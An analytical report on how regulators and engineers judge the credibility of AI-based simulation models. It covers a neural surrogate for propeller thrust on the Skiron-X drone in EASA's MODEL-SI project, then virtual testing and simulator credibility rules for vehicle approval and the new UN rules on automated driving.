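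The aircraft was the Skiron-X, a 22 kg drone with a 5-metre wingspan made by Aurora Flight Sciences, a Boeing company. Four propellers lift it, two in front of the wing and two behind, and a fifth at the tail pushes it forward. As the drone speeds up from a hover, the rear propellers run in air that the front propellers and the wing have already disturbed, so they produce less thrust at the same rotational speed. This interaction is hard to simulate, and the team had three methods to choose from:

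| Method | Time per sample | Use in the project |
|---|---|---|
| Blade-element model, which leaves out the interaction | A few seconds | About 2,000 training samples |
| DUST, an open-source program that tracks the swirling wakes | A few hours | About 60 training samples at first |
| Computational fluid dynamics (CFD), a detailed fluid simulation | About a week | Comparison only |

The team had planned to use CFD as its reference. To save time, it first replaced each propeller in the simulation with a thin disk, but this works only when the air flows almost straight through the disk. Simulating the turning blades gave better results, but even 60 such simulations, run one after another, would have taken more than a year. The best training data therefore came from DUST, which was not in the original plan.

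The learned part of the flight model predicts the thrust and torque of all five propellers from eight inputs: the airspeed, two angles of the oncoming air and the five propeller speeds. Conventional equations handle the wing, the structure and the controls. The team trained a neural network on the samples that took little computing time, froze some of its layers and retrained the rest on the DUST results. This method, called transfer learning, lets a network learn the general pattern from plentiful data and correct it with scarce data.

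The network is also Bayesian, which means it has a mean and a spread for each weight instead of a single value, and it draws new weights from these every time it makes a prediction. The layer sizes imply 87,466 weights, and two numbers for each gives the 174,932 parameters that the team reports. Repeating a prediction many times produces an average and a standard deviation, and the team used the standard deviation as its estimate of uncertainty.

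### A low test error that hid wrong predictions

The first networks did well on the test set. But Vaiuso (2024), in *Machine Learning models*, reports that when the team checked predictions by hand, every model was wrong in some flow conditions. The 64 DUST runs were too strongly correlated. For example, if two propellers nearly always turn at the same speed in the data, a network can't learn which of them caused a change in thrust, and a test set with the same correlation won't reveal the mistake.

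The team ran 52 more DUST simulations, using the network's uncertainty to choose the conditions. It also made 888 synthetic samples by setting a propeller's speed, thrust and torque to zero, interpolating between existing results, or changing one propeller's speed and adjusting its thrust along a known curve. The retrained network passed the manual checks.

The final data set had 1,004 samples, of which only 116 came directly from DUST. The team set aside 15 per cent for testing. If it chose these at random, the test set contained about 17 DUST runs and 133 synthetic samples. Many of the synthetic samples would be easy to predict, because the team derived them from results the network had trained on. A stricter test would use only DUST runs that the team had not used to make synthetic samples.

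The team published two sets of average errors:

| Model | June 2024 | November 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained on cheap samples only | 8.5% | 4.88% |
| Network trained on DUST data only | 6.4% | 10.8% |
| Network with transfer learning | 1.8% | 3.06% |
| Co-kriging | 5.9% | 3.9% |

Co-kriging is an established statistical method that also combines low-fidelity and high-fidelity data. The November figures, from EASA's *MODEL-SI Final dissemination event* (2024), are averages over five rounds, each tested on a different fifth of the data, so they depend less on any single split. The network's lead over co-kriging shrank from 4.1 percentage points to 0.8. The team also reported an average confidence for each model, such as 97.3 per cent for the network with transfer learning. These confidence figures are identical in both sets of results, although all the errors changed. A certifier would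 want to know whether the team had recalculated them.

The network's lead of 0.8 points is small given that it takes about 14 times as long to train. Vaiuso's better argument for the network is that co-kriging did poorly outside the range of its training data and where the output changes sharply.

### Close to DUST, but further from the airflow simulations

The 3.06 per cent describes how far the network was from its data, and the best of those data came from DUST. As with any surrogate, DUST's own error comes on top. The final presentation includes a comparison of DUST with three CFD simulations of the complete drone at one operating point:

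| Simulation | Front propeller thrust | Rear propeller thrust | Wing force coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| DUST | 22.72 N | 19.5 N | 0.373 |
| Steady CFD, coarse grid | 26.81 N | 21.02 N | 0.263 |
| Steady CFD, fine grid | 27.63 N | 22.13 N | 0.267 |
| Time-varying CFD, fine grid | 24.9 N | 17.8 N | 0.282 |

DUST's front thrust is 9 per cent below the time-varying CFD result and 18 per cent below the steady one on the fine grid, which is 27.63 N. If the network's thrust is 3.06 per cent above DUST's, at 23.42 N, it is still 15 per cent below the steady result. If it is 3.06 per cent below DUST's, it is 20 per cent below the steady result. A network that copied DUST perfectly would have an average error of zero on DUST data and still be 9 to 18 per cent below the CFD results.

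The team couldn't multiply DUST's thrust by a single correction factor, because for the rear propeller it is 7 and 12 per cent below the steady simulations but 10 per cent above the time-varying one. DUST's wing force is 32 to 42 per cent higher than in CFD. That difference doesn't affect the network's score, because the network doesn't predict wing forces, but it would matter to anyone using DUST for wing loads.

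CFD isn't exact either. The highest CFD value for the rear propeller is 24 per cent above the lowest, and the team expected a more detailed treatment of turbulence to give substantially better results. Results at a single operating point also can't establish a limit on the error elsewhere. But these differences are several times larger than the 3.06 per cent, so better simulations or thrust measurements would probably have improved the model more than further work on the network.

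In flight, much of a thrust error would become an error in propeller speed, because the controls adjust the speed until the propellers produce the thrust the aircraft needs. Thrust grows roughly with the square of the speed, so a propeller that produces 27.63 N where the model predicts 22.72 N needs about 9 per cent less speed than predicted for the same thrust. An engineer looking for resonance between the propellers and the wing could then check the wrong speeds.

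### What the flights could confirm

Aurora flew the drone in hovering and wing-borne flight with additional accelerometers and strain gauges, neither of which measures propeller thrust directly. The team did not train the network on the flight data, which made a fair test possible. However, *Flight Simulation Model of a Multi-Fidelity Digital Twin of an eVTOL Drone*, by Pedrioli, Vaiuso and colleagues, uses the data only to assess the model's "qualitative response".

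One comparison covered steady wing-borne flight, straight and in turns. The flight model gave plausible values for the speed of the rear-mounted pusher propeller, the elevator angle and the bending of the wing at its root. It underestimated drag, and therefore the pusher speed needed to overcome it. The elevator angle and the bending were almost the same with and without the network, so their agreement with the flights supports the conventional equations but provides little evidence about the network.

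The network should help most in the transition from hovering to wing-borne flight, where the wakes matter. The simulated rear propellers had to turn faster than the front ones to make up for the disturbed air when the simulation used the network, but their speeds were nearly the same when it used the blade-element model. The network's result makes physical sense, and Pedrioli and colleagues call it more realistic. But they compared two versions of their own simulation. A direct test would have compared the simulation with propeller speeds recorded during a real transition.

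For the third comparison, on gusts, the team compared the simulated bending of the wing and acceleration of the drone with measurements at 14 points in the flights. It adjusted the strength of the simulated gusts to match both. Pedrioli and colleagues take the agreement to demonstrate the model's "validity and reliability", which is too strong, because part of the agreement comes from the adjustment. The pattern across the 14 points is still some evidence for the model if the team used one gust strength for all of them, but very little evidence is left if it chose a new strength for each point.

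*Lesson Learned* (Apicella, Coretti and colleagues, 2024) mentions three problems with the measurements: wind, propeller vibration and a lack of sensors for the angle of the oncoming air. Without measurements of that angle, it is hard to tell whether a difference between simulation and flight comes from the model or the weather.

### Uncertainty that did not rise with the error

The network's uncertainty estimates helped the team choose the 52 additional DUST runs, and they grew during the simulated transition, where an engineer should be more careful. But according to the final presentation, the uncertainty sometimes stayed about the same when the error was higher, so an engineer who relied on it to find bad predictions would miss some.

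The spread also can't reveal an error shared by all the training data, such as DUST underestimating front thrust in every run. Pedrioli and colleagues did not address random variation in the aircraft and its surroundings, such as manufacturing tolerances and inaccurate pressure measurements.

EASA's project summary had suggested using these estimates to validate the model. The model would give a range for each new prediction and pass if the values from CFD or physical tests fell within the ranges. For a prediction equal to DUST's 22.72 N, the range would have to extend 22 per cent upwards to include the highest CFD value. Neither the conference paper nor the final presentation reports how many CFD or flight values fell within the network's ranges. The criterion also needs a limit on the ranges' width, because a model with ranges of plus or minus 50 per cent would pass easily and be of little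 use.

### Random answers and lost speed

Adding the network to the conventional flight model caused a problem that testing the network alone would not have shown. A solver finds the settings for steady flight by changing the controls in small steps until all the forces balance. This relies on the same settings always producing the same forces. A Bayesian network gives a slightly different thrust each time, so the solver may respond to random variation as if its last step had caused it. The team had to adapt its method.

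The simulation also ran much slower with the network than with the blade-element model, and in some conditions it ran slower than real time. One prediction took about 0.025 seconds, so if a simulation needs 100 predictions per second of flight, each second of flight takes 2.5 seconds to simulate. That is too slow for a piloted simulator, but it matters little to an engineer who wants to calculate thousands of load cases overnight, because DUST needs hours for each one.

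### "Everything is gap!"

*Report on the Stakeholder Workshops* (Righi and Pedrioli, 2024) reports that about 70 people attended the project's first workshop, in April 2023. They asked, among other things, whether an authority might accept an AI-based model as evidence of compliance when there is little flight-test data. About 35 people attended the second workshop, in July 2024, and again discussed validation and certification.

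The project's closest answer is a gap analysis in *Regulation Guidance with AI* (Pedrazzini, Pedrioli and colleagues, 2024). It covers VTOL.2245, the aeroelasticity rule in EASA's special condition for vertical take-off aircraft. Aeroelasticity is the interaction between airflow and a flexible structure. Its most feared form is flutter, a vibration that draws energy from the airflow and can grow until the structure breaks. The team compared EASA's means of compliance for this rule with what a certifier would need to know about a learned model, and concluded, "Everything is gap!" The means of compliance assume deterministic, physics-based models and require no information about the use of AI.

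That conclusion is a fair description of one document, but EASA's general rules for calculation tools still apply, so an applicant would have some guidance to start from. Most of the project's flutter analysis was also conventional, since the network supplied only the steady propeller thrust and the rest came from established equations. The analysis found no instability in hovering or wing-borne flight.

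To close the gap, Pedrazzini and colleagues propose a set of records and a list of tests. The records follow EASA's concept paper on AI and include a shortened version of its learning assurance process. An applicant would also describe the model's users, their tasks, and the outputs that need an explanation. A risk analysis would examine how the model could fail and what risk remains after mitigation.

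The tests are more specific to the aircraft. They include hovering at different weights, altitudes and temperatures, stability and control in many conditions, and complete simulated missions with a pilot. For aeroelasticity, the model would have to cover all the failures and adverse conditions that the means of compliance already require. MODEL-SI's own model would not get far through the list:

| Proposed evidence | What MODEL-SI had |
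|---|---|
| Validation on high-fidelity results that the model has not seen | CFD results for the complete drone at one operating point |
| Data on failures and extreme conditions | Cheap samples well beyond normal flight, but few DUST runs |
| Output that stays consistent when inputs change slightly | Output that varies even when the inputs stay the same |
| Uncertainty for every output | Estimates that did not always rise with the error |

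The project was 20 months of research and did not apply for any approval, so this is not a criticism of it. Getting from a good average error to a compliance report would still take much work. Pedrazzini and colleagues conclude that following EASA's concept paper helps to build trustworthy processes but not trustworthy products.

Their proposal to have the model keep learning from new data throughout the aircraft's life could make certification harder. ZHAW's *Case study training material* (2024) explains that there is "no static final model". An applicant would still have to freeze and validate a version for each compliance report.

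### Finding dangerous conditions, and a certification chatbot

The team also used AI to search the simulated flights for dangerous conditions. A clustering program, which groups cases with similar features, found that loads were highest at certain combinations of gust strength and gust length, as engineers already knew. When the team added the drone's mass as a variable, the program found a particular mass at which the loads rose, probably because of a resonance.

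An engineer can check such a finding with a conventional simulation, so the program needs little trust as long as it only adds cases to examine. The team also suggests planning flight tests according to the model's uncertainty, which would require more trust. If the uncertainty is low where the error is high, the plan could leave out the flights that would have exposed the error. The team answered "Probably not or not yet" to the question of whether AI could run the whole certification process.

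Finally, the team studied how to build a chatbot that answers questions about certification. The team used OpenAI's GPT-4o, now far behind current models, and gave it access to EASA's specifications for drones, small aeroplanes, small helicopters and vertical take-off aircraft. The chatbot was supposed to stick to EASA's texts and make no judgements about airworthiness. The team listed several unsolved problems, including overconfident wrong answers, inconsistent replies to similar questions and the need to keep up with changing rules. It had not yet chosen a reliable measure of answer quality, and the final presentation includes no figure for how often the chatbot got a rule wrong.

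## How vehicle approval assesses virtual tests

European law lists approval tests that a vehicle maker may replace with simulation. Most of them concern the shape or strength of a part, so the maker can check its model against a physical test of the same kind. A simulator for automated driving is harder to check because it has to imitate streets, weather, sensors and other drivers, and some makers use neural networks for these tasks. European and UN rules require a broader credibility assessment for such simulators, but largely let the maker propose how accurate the simulators must be.

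### The tests a simulation can replace

A manufacturer needs the approval authority's agreement to use a virtual test for approval. Annex VIII of Regulation 2018/858, as consolidated by the European Union (2024), covers 19 subjects. Ten mainly concern geometry, such as the driver's field of view or the radius of an edge that a pedestrian might hit. Seven mainly concern strength, including that of door latches, towing devices and the guards that stop a car from sliding under a truck.

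Each subject has its own limits. For windscreen wipers, a simulation may determine only the area they sweep. For interior fittings, it may measure curves and projections, but not where the test requires pressing on the part. The annex also allows a computer simulation to replace the rollover test of a complete bus. Frontal and side crash tests of cars are not on the list.

Some UN regulations explicitly allow simulation. SVS FEM's *Simulation Credibility* (2026), slides from an engineering software company, lists such rules on gas and hydrogen tanks, stability control, emergency braking and driver assistance. An amendment added this option to the rule on emergency braking in light vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R152* (2024), an entry on a website that tracks vehicle rulemaking.

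Teixeira and Laso (2025), of the automotive engineering and testing company IDIADA, describe the Annex VIII procedure in *Integration of Virtual Testing Methods in Commercial Vehicle*. The technical service first examines how the manufacturer builds its model and compares a simulation with a physical test. If the results are realistic, conservative and stable, the service issues a validation report. The report covers only certain paragraphs of one regulation, so a model validated for a rear guard needs a new validation for a side guard.

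The maker can then use the model for approval. The maker simulates the variant least likely to pass and, if that variant passes, can get the whole family of vehicles approved without further simulations.

If a manufacturer uses a neural network to pick the weakest variant, the network affects the approval without appearing in the validation report, like the earlier network that chose load cases for an aircraft panel. Suppose a truck maker has 300 variants of a guard, which may bend by at most 100 mm, and uses a network to find the weakest. The network predicts 93 mm for variant A and 90 mm for variant B. The maker simulates A with the validated model, gets 92 mm and receives approval for the family. If B would actually bend by 104 mm, the maker has sold an unsafe guard even though the validated model's result for A was correct. Simulating the 20 variants that the network ranks as weakest,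 plus a random sample of the others, would reduce this risk.

A maker could also propose the network itself as the "mathematical model" in Annex VIII, since the term does not exclude learned models. But the model has to reflect the complexity of the structure, and agreement with one physical test would be weak evidence of the network's accuracy on the other 299 variants.

### A truck guard that matched its test

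Teixeira and Laso compared finite-element models of two versions of a generic rear guard, one with bolted joints and one with welded joints, with physical tests. They measured the materials' behaviour in separate laboratory tests.

Under a load of 65 kN, the welded guard moved by at most 12.22 mm in the test and 12.15 mm in the simulation, a difference of about 0.6 per cent. The permanent displacement, evidently measured at another point, was 74.28 mm in the test and 74.42 mm in the simulation. The test and simulation curves diverged after the peak, and Teixeira and Laso attribute this to the hydraulic cylinder that applied the load.

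The bolted guard better illustrates what a model can miss. In the test, two bolts sheared off at 80 kN. The simulation showed an intact guard because its simplified bolts could not break. The engineers found the problem by reading the forces on the simulated bolts. The forces on the two that broke in the test were above the rupture limit, and the force on a third was just below it.

Someone who looked only at the simulated displacement could therefore have passed a guard whose bolts were breaking. The model may also have underestimated the forces on the remaining bolts, because in a real guard they take on more load when their neighbours break. A surrogate trained on this model would reproduce the error.

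The study compares one test with one simulation for each guard, which is not enough to establish an error band. Its loads were also lower than those the rule requires for heavy trucks. Above about 22 tonnes, the rule requires 180 kN at some points and 100 kN at others, so a maker of these trucks would need validation at higher loads.

### Euro NCAP asks for predictions before the test

Euro NCAP rates new cars for consumers but does not approve them. Like EASA, it asks for predictions before the test. Carmakers must submit their simulations at least two weeks before the physical sled tests, which subject a car body on rails to the acceleration of a crash.

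The carmaker may choose its own computer model of the crash dummy, but Euro NCAP requires the model to pass a qualification first. The carmaker then simulates the prescribed crashes and submits the data in a set format. Euro NCAP's *Supporting Protocol Crash Protection Virtual Testing* (2025) has separate criteria for the simulation's quality, its validation against the test and its acceptance.

Publishing the acceptance criteria prevents a maker from choosing a tolerance after seeing its own error. The protocol also provides for repeating simulations with adjusted boundary conditions. This is fair if, for instance, the sled accelerated 3 per cent harder than planned, because the original simulation described a different crash. It would be less fair if the maker also changed the seat's stiffness.

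Euro NCAP has a similar scheme for systems that avoid crashes. Its *Supporting Protocol Safe Driving Crash Avoidance Virtual Testing* (2025) defines "perfect perception", in which the simulated car recognises every object with certainty once it is within an idealised field of view. A simulation on this basis can show whether the car brakes hard enough for a cyclist it has detected, but not whether a real camera would detect the cyclist against a low sun.

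### The credibility file for a driving simulator

A driverless vehicle's safety case must cover perception. In the EU, Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 has set approval rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022. It initially limited each vehicle type to 1,500 registrations a year. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) lifted that limit for automated valet parking, where cars park themselves at very low speed, and added technical requirements for it.

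A maker that uses simulation to support such an approval must document the whole toolchain, meaning the models and programs that work together in the simulator. The table shows how the main requirements apply to a simulated shuttle that has to brake for a pedestrian.

| Part of the assessment | What the maker could document for the pedestrian test |
|---|---|
| Tool management | The exact version of the simulator that produced each result |
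| Team competence | Training of the people who validated the simulator and of those who use it |
| Input data | Where the camera recordings and braking measurements came from, and how good they are |
| Assumptions and limits | Dry roads, daylight, speeds up to 30 km/h |
| Verification | Checks for programming errors, numerical errors and sensitivity to small changes |
| Validation | Comparison of detection, braking and stopping distance with real tests |
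| Uncertainty | How far errors in the inputs, parameters and structure of the model could shift the stopping point |

How closely the assessor examines a simulation depends on how serious an error could be and how much the simulation influences the automated driving system. The rules draw on tool qualification in ISO 26262 and divide models and tools into those that clearly need the full assessment, those for which the assessor decides, and those that don't need it. The model of the shuttle's camera would probably need the full assessment, while a program that only replays finished simulations for visitors would not.

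The maker also defines the measures for comparing simulation with reality and the tolerance for differences between them. It must show that this tolerance suits the purpose of the test. This flexibility makes sense because an error of half a metre matters more in a car park than on an empty motorway. But two makers can propose different tolerances for similar vehicles, and each authority has to judge whether the proposal is strict enough.

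Uncertainty may oblige the maker to add a safety margin. Suppose the simulated shuttle stops 1 metre short of the pedestrian. If uncertainty about the detection time shifts the stopping point by a standard deviation of 0.4 metres and uncertainty about tyre grip by 0.5 metres, and the two are independent, the total is

√(0.4² + 0.5²) ≈ 0.64 metres.

With a margin of two standard deviations, the shuttle would have to stop about 1.3 metres short in the simulation, so 1 metre is not enough.

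The European Union also asks makers to distinguish random variation, such as differences between pedestrians, from uncertainty caused by lack of knowledge. More tests can reduce this uncertainty but not the random variation. One suggested way to estimate the uncertainty in a model's structure is to compare different modelling approaches. For a learned camera model, this could mean running the same scenes through a model based on optics.

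The maker collects the evidence in a "simulation handbook". The authority assesses the documentation and may run physical tests of the complete toolchain. Under the regulation, however, the authority must not substitute its own judgement of the analysts' competence for the maker's. It can ask for training records and procedures, but if it doubts the analysts, its best option may be to compare their predictions with new physical tests.

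Other rules and guidance use similar methods. The UN's guidelines for its New Assessment/Test Method (NATM), which combines simulation with track tests, road tests, audits and monitoring in service, set out much the same framework. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), on systems that help a driver steer and control speed, also has an annex on toolchain credibility. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) offers technical guidance on applying the EU assessment. TechWorks' *Guidelines for the creation of a sensor model simulation handbook* (2026) proposes a separate handbook for camera, radar and lidar models, covering each model within the simulator where engineers use it.

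### Learned sensors, reconstructed streets and generated traffic

The EU's credibility rules have no separate requirements for neural networks in the toolchain. A learned component has to meet the same requirements as a conventional one, and some of these are harder for it to meet than others.

A learned sensor model predicts what a camera, radar or lidar would record. A developer trains it on pairs of scenes and real recordings, so it can reproduce effects that are hard to calculate, such as radar reflections under a bridge. But a model trained only on dry-weather recordings has no sound basis for predicting how spray from a lorry affects a lidar. The maker should either exclude spray from the domain of use or collect recordings of it.

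Scene reconstruction turns recordings of a real street into a three-dimensional model that can generate images from new positions. Engineers can then repeat a drive with the car in another lane or with an added pedestrian. The reconstruction is most reliable close to the original camera path. If the cameras never recorded the space behind a parked van, the software has to leave a gap or invent what is there. A useful validation would be to drive the same street twice, in different lanes, and use the first recording to predict the second.

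Traffic generators learn from recordings how other drivers, cyclists and pedestrians move. The simulated road users can react to the tested car, unlike those in a replayed recording. A generator's mistakes may be hard to spot because each movement looks plausible on its own. Suppose 1 in 200 real drivers refuses to let a car merge, but only 1 in 1,000 generated drivers does. In a million simulated merges, the tested car meets about 1,000 such drivers instead of 5,000. If these encounters cause nearly all the collisions, the simulator understates the collision rate by a factor of about five.

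To find failures faster, a maker can generate traffic with a higher share of aggressive drivers than real roads have. It then has to correct for that difference before it estimates the collision rate on real roads. The test also isn't independent if the maker trained the driving system in traffic from the same generator. The system may have learned to rely on other drivers always braking for it, and the test would miss this because the drivers in it brake too.

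Some simulators combine these tasks in a "world model", a network that predicts the next images from the previous ones and the car's actions. Errors can grow because the network uses its own output to make the next prediction. For example, a cyclist might fade from the images after four seconds, and the car would then get a good score for driving on an empty road.

Several of the EU's requirements are useful for assessing world models. Makers must describe the variance of models with random output, be able to repeat a run exactly, and trace each result to the version that produced it. If a hosted world model were updated without documentation, makers could not tell which version produced a result. The regulation is less helpful on verification. It suggests comparisons with exact solutions "if applicable", but no exact solution exists for a generated street.

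The regulation calls for validation scenarios that are sufficient to show that the toolchain will perform the same way in other scenarios. As with panel strength, that claim is easier to support for a physics-based model than for a learned one, so a learned camera model needs a narrow domain of use.

### Why a realistic image can still mislead

People judge an image by whether the street looks right, but a perception network may react to details they ignore, such as sensor noise, edge sharpness or slight changes in texture. A pedestrian inserted into the image might have a faint outline that an engineer would never notice but that makes detection easier. The simulated car would then brake earlier than the real one.

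At 30 km/h, the shuttle travels another 1.7 metres during a delay of 0.2 seconds. With this delay, a shuttle that brakes at 6 m/s² and stops 1 metre short of the pedestrian in the simulation would hit a real pedestrian at about 10 km/h.

An average measure of image quality can hide the error, because a pedestrian takes up few pixels. In a 1,920 by 1,080 pixel image from a typical camera with a focal length of 2,000 pixels, a person 1.7 metres tall and 0.5 metres wide covers about 85 by 25 pixels at 40 metres, or about 0.1 per cent of the image. A simulator that reproduces the road, buildings and sky almost perfectly could therefore get the pedestrian wrong with little effect on its score.

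It is more informative to run the perception network on real and simulated versions of the same scenes. Even then, equal detection rates are not enough. Here are invented results for 1,000 pedestrians:

| | Detected in simulation | Missed in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Detected in reality | 965 | 15 |
| Missed in reality | 15 | 5 |

The simulator reproduces only 5 of the network's 20 real misses, even though the network detects 98 per cent of pedestrians in both versions. Engineers who use the simulator to find dangerous situations would overlook the other 15 misses and spend time on 15 problems that don't occur in reality. A maker should therefore report how often the simulator reproduces individual failures, as well as the two averages.

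The comparison also has to cover the timing of missed detections. A camera that misses a pedestrian in every tenth image may cause little delay, but the same number of misses in a row can leave the pedestrian undetected for a second. If real misses cluster, a simulator that spreads them evenly would make the perception system look safer than it is. Validation should therefore include the longest gap in detection and the moment braking starts.

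A perception network that performs worse in simulation than in reality can make the car look safer than it is. If simulated radar noise makes the car brake too often, the car drives more slowly and may avoid a collision that it would have on a real road. The maker has to check how an error affects the whole vehicle's behaviour before deciding whether the error is conservative.

### Data gaps and hazards that nobody has listed

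ISO 21448 covers dangers that arise when nothing in the vehicle is broken. For example, a camera may work as designed but fail to recognise a person carrying a mattress. The standard calls the absence of unreasonable risk from such limitations "safety of the intended functionality". It distinguishes hazardous situations that engineers know about from those they have yet to discover.

Simulation is well suited to testing known hazards but weaker at finding unknown ones. Once engineers have thought of a mattress on the road, they can vary its size, colour and angle thousands of times. A traffic generator can combine familiar elements in surprising ways, but it is unlikely to produce an object missing from both its training data and its library. Road driving therefore remains necessary even if the simulator is accurate in every known situation.

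Statistics can give a rough idea of how much remains undiscovered. Suppose test cars record *N* unusual situations and *n*<sub>1</sub> of the types appear only once. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next unusual situation will be of a new type is

P(new type) ≈ *n*<sub>1</sub>/*N*.

If 40 types each appear only once in 500 records, the chance that the next record shows a new type is about 8 per cent. This estimate holds only for similar roads and weather, and it doesn't measure how dangerous a new type would be. It also depends on whether engineers count a person with a mattress and a person with a door as the same type.

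ISO/PAS 8800 covers the data used for AI in vehicles. It names desirable properties of a data set and also treats the data set as an engineering product that needs requirements, design, verification, validation and maintenance. A team can apply this to a simulator by asking how a gap in the data could lead to a wrong test result. For instance, if the camera model's data include no wet roads at night, the model may leave out reflections that interfere with the real camera. The team would then add recordings, restrict the use of the simulator or plan a physical test.

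ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 complement each other. If road driving revealed a hazard under ISO 21448, the team would add it to the data requirements under ISO/PAS 8800 and could then check whether the updated simulator reproduces the hazard.

EU rules also require monitoring after approval. Manufacturers must notify authorities of critical accidents without delay and report safety-relevant occurrences every year. The annual report must show that the vehicle's performance is consistent with what the manufacturer assessed before sale. If a simulator predicted one hard braking manoeuvre per 1,000 km and the vehicles record five, the authority has a reason to re-examine the simulator even if nobody has been hurt.

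### The new UN rules

On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle standards forum adopted its first global rules for fully automated driving, as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports. The rules are UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26. They take effect in January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026).

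A type-approval authority reviews the maker's safety case under the UN Regulation, while a designated assessor may do so under the GTR, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). A country that supports the GTR still has to bring it into national law. Each signatory is expected to begin a process for adopting all or part of it, according to a US government notice in the Federal Register.

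Neither text relies on a single pass mark for safe driving. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), from the law firm Sidley, describes the approach as a safety case, a structured argument supported by evidence. The maker needs an audited safety management system and has to test the vehicle virtually, on a track and on real roads. After sale, the maker monitors and reports how the vehicles perform.

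The maker uses simulation as evidence in the safety case, and the assessor may use it to confirm the maker's claims. GlobalAutoRegs records an explanation that the assessor's test should stay within the scope and capability of the toolchain. This restriction is useful, but an assessor who uses the maker's own simulator may repeat the maker's error. A different simulator or a track test would be a more independent check.

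The requirements for simulators became more explicit shortly before adoption. A proposal of 10 June, recorded in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would require manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each toolchain. According to rFpro's *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement*, the draft GTR also calls for estimates of numerical error and explanations of differences between simulated and real results. rFpro sells driving simulators, so it has a commercial interest in describing simulation as essential.

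Much of the practical detail is still under discussion. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) describes draft guidance on the evidence that makers should provide. A UN working party was due to consider the draft in September. GlobalAutoRegs reports that experts agreed the existing framework generally applies to end-to-end systems, in which one network turns sensor data into driving decisions. Japan wants to look further at how investigators could explain such a system's failures.

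UN experts are also discussing virtual testing as an optional alternative to physical tests under other vehicle regulations. Britain and the European Commission have proposed rules based on UN Regulation No. 185, while OICA, the international carmakers' association, has proposed a multi-layer approach. In November, GlobalAutoRegs listed the open issues as definitions, credibility levels, safety margins and the qualifications of authorities and technical services. A separate UN document on AI in vehicles is due in June 2027. A maker can prepare its simulation handbook now, but can't yet be sure every authority will expect the same safety margin.

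### Who checks the simulation

American makers certify their own vehicles, so no certifier reviews a virtual test before sale. The United States has endorsed the new global rules, according to Xinhua's *UN official hails 1st global driverless vehicle rules, praises China's role* (2026), but the endorsement alone does not require makers to submit a simulation handbook to NHTSA.

The European vehicle and aviation systems both involve an authority before sale, but divide the work differently:

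| | Aircraft structure, EU | Automated vehicle, EU | Car, United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| First check of the simulation | Applicant's independent verification function | Maker's internal review | Maker |
| Judgement of the team | EASA approves the design organisation | Maker justifies its confidence in the team | Maker |
| Permitted error | Applicant justifies it to EASA, with common values as a guide | Maker proposes and justifies it | Maker |
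| Outside check before sale | EASA, to a degree that depends on risk | Approval authority or technical service | None |
| Outside tests | EASA may attend the applicant's tests | Authority may test the vehicle and the toolchain | NHTSA tests some cars after sale |

EASA can rely more on an applicant's internal checks because it has approved the organisation that performs them, whereas a vehicle authority depends more on its technical service. Under Regulation 2018/858, a technical service that uses virtual tests must prove that it can work with computer-aided engineering tools, and the maker must give it the necessary software or access. A technical service that can run the maker's software may still fail to recognise a misleading camera model.

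The technical service may even be the maker's own in-house laboratory, which the regulation lets authorities designate for certain subjects. Seven of these subjects, including towing devices, wipers and the installation of lights, overlap at least partly with the 19 open to virtual testing. The approval authority still receives the validation report, but it may be the first outsider to look at the model. This may be acceptable for the area swept by a wiper, which is easy to measure. But a learned driving simulator needs an assessor with its own test recordings and staff who know how perception networks fail.

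## How public claims differ from auditable case studies

Companies that announce AI engineering tools usually describe how fast or accurate the tools are. An outsider needs more than that to judge whether a safety decision could rest on them. An auditable case study is a published account that is detailed enough for such a check. For the panel network, the company would have to publish:

- the decision that the prediction supported, such as leaving out the solver run for 300 panels
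- the frozen version of the tool that made the prediction
- the domain of use, such as aluminium panels with skins between 1.2 and 4 mm thick
- a comparison of the predictions with physical tests, including the tests where the network was wrong
- the name of whoever accepted the result, and the certification credit they gave it

If a company doesn't state which version of its network it tested, the good results may come from a version it has since retrained. If it leaves out the failures, readers can't tell whether 10 accurate predictions were the only 10 it made or the best 10 of 40.

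Engineers already publish much of this for conventional simulations. CCSA (2016), the crash-safety centre at George Mason University, released slides on its computer model of a 2010 Toyota Yaris. The slides give the solver's name and revision number, and list NHTSA's crash tests of the car by number so anyone can look them up. They also show where the model differs from the car, such as its weight of 1,102 kg instead of 1,078 kg and its yaw inertia (resistance to turning about a vertical axis), which is about 4.5 per cent too high. Other engineers can then decide whether these differences matter for their purpose.

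### Design aids, studies, certificates and acceptance

A company can have good evidence for one kind of claim about a tool and none for another. The most modest claim is that the tool is a design aid that helps engineers choose what to examine next. IBM Research describes an experiment with the racing-car maker Dallara, whose engineers designed several versions of a diffuser, the part under the rear of a car that increases downforce. A conventional airflow simulation took several hours to evaluate the versions, a surrogate model took about 10 seconds, and both picked the same best design. This is encouraging, but if there were five versions, a random choice would also have matched the simulation one time in five. The result also doesn't show how accurately the surrogate predicted downforce.

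In an internal validation, a company compares the tool's output with its own simulations or tests but does not publish the results. The work may be excellent, but outsiders cannot check it. A published study lets them examine the method and the errors, although the engineers may now use a different version of the tool.

A tool certificate is an assessor's confirmation that a tool is suitable for certain uses. Acceptance by an authority means that the authority agrees the tool's output helps show that a particular aircraft or car meets a requirement. Only this acceptance involves certification credit.

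### Eight claims from aviation and cars

Airbus and the French AI company Mistral announced a partnership in May 2026. Airbus (2026) listed AI-driven simulation, for instance to optimise aircraft parts, among the potential areas for collaboration, some of which were already under way. The list reproduced by European Security & Defence (2026) also includes support for engineers during development, testing and certification. Mistral's co-founder Timothée Lacroix said the partnership would "contribute to improve flight safety", according to Quartz (2026). Airbus Defence and Space has published more detail about another tool, the fatigue predictor described by Ladrón and colleagues.

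Vector and Qt Group both offer coding tools for safety-critical software, including software for aircraft. Vector's AI test generator is the headline feature of VectorCAST 2026, according to eeNews Europe. Qt Group advertises its code analyser, Axivion, with the slogan "AI in Your Workflow. Not in the Analysis." Customers can connect a language model of their choice to help them understand and fix the analyser's findings.

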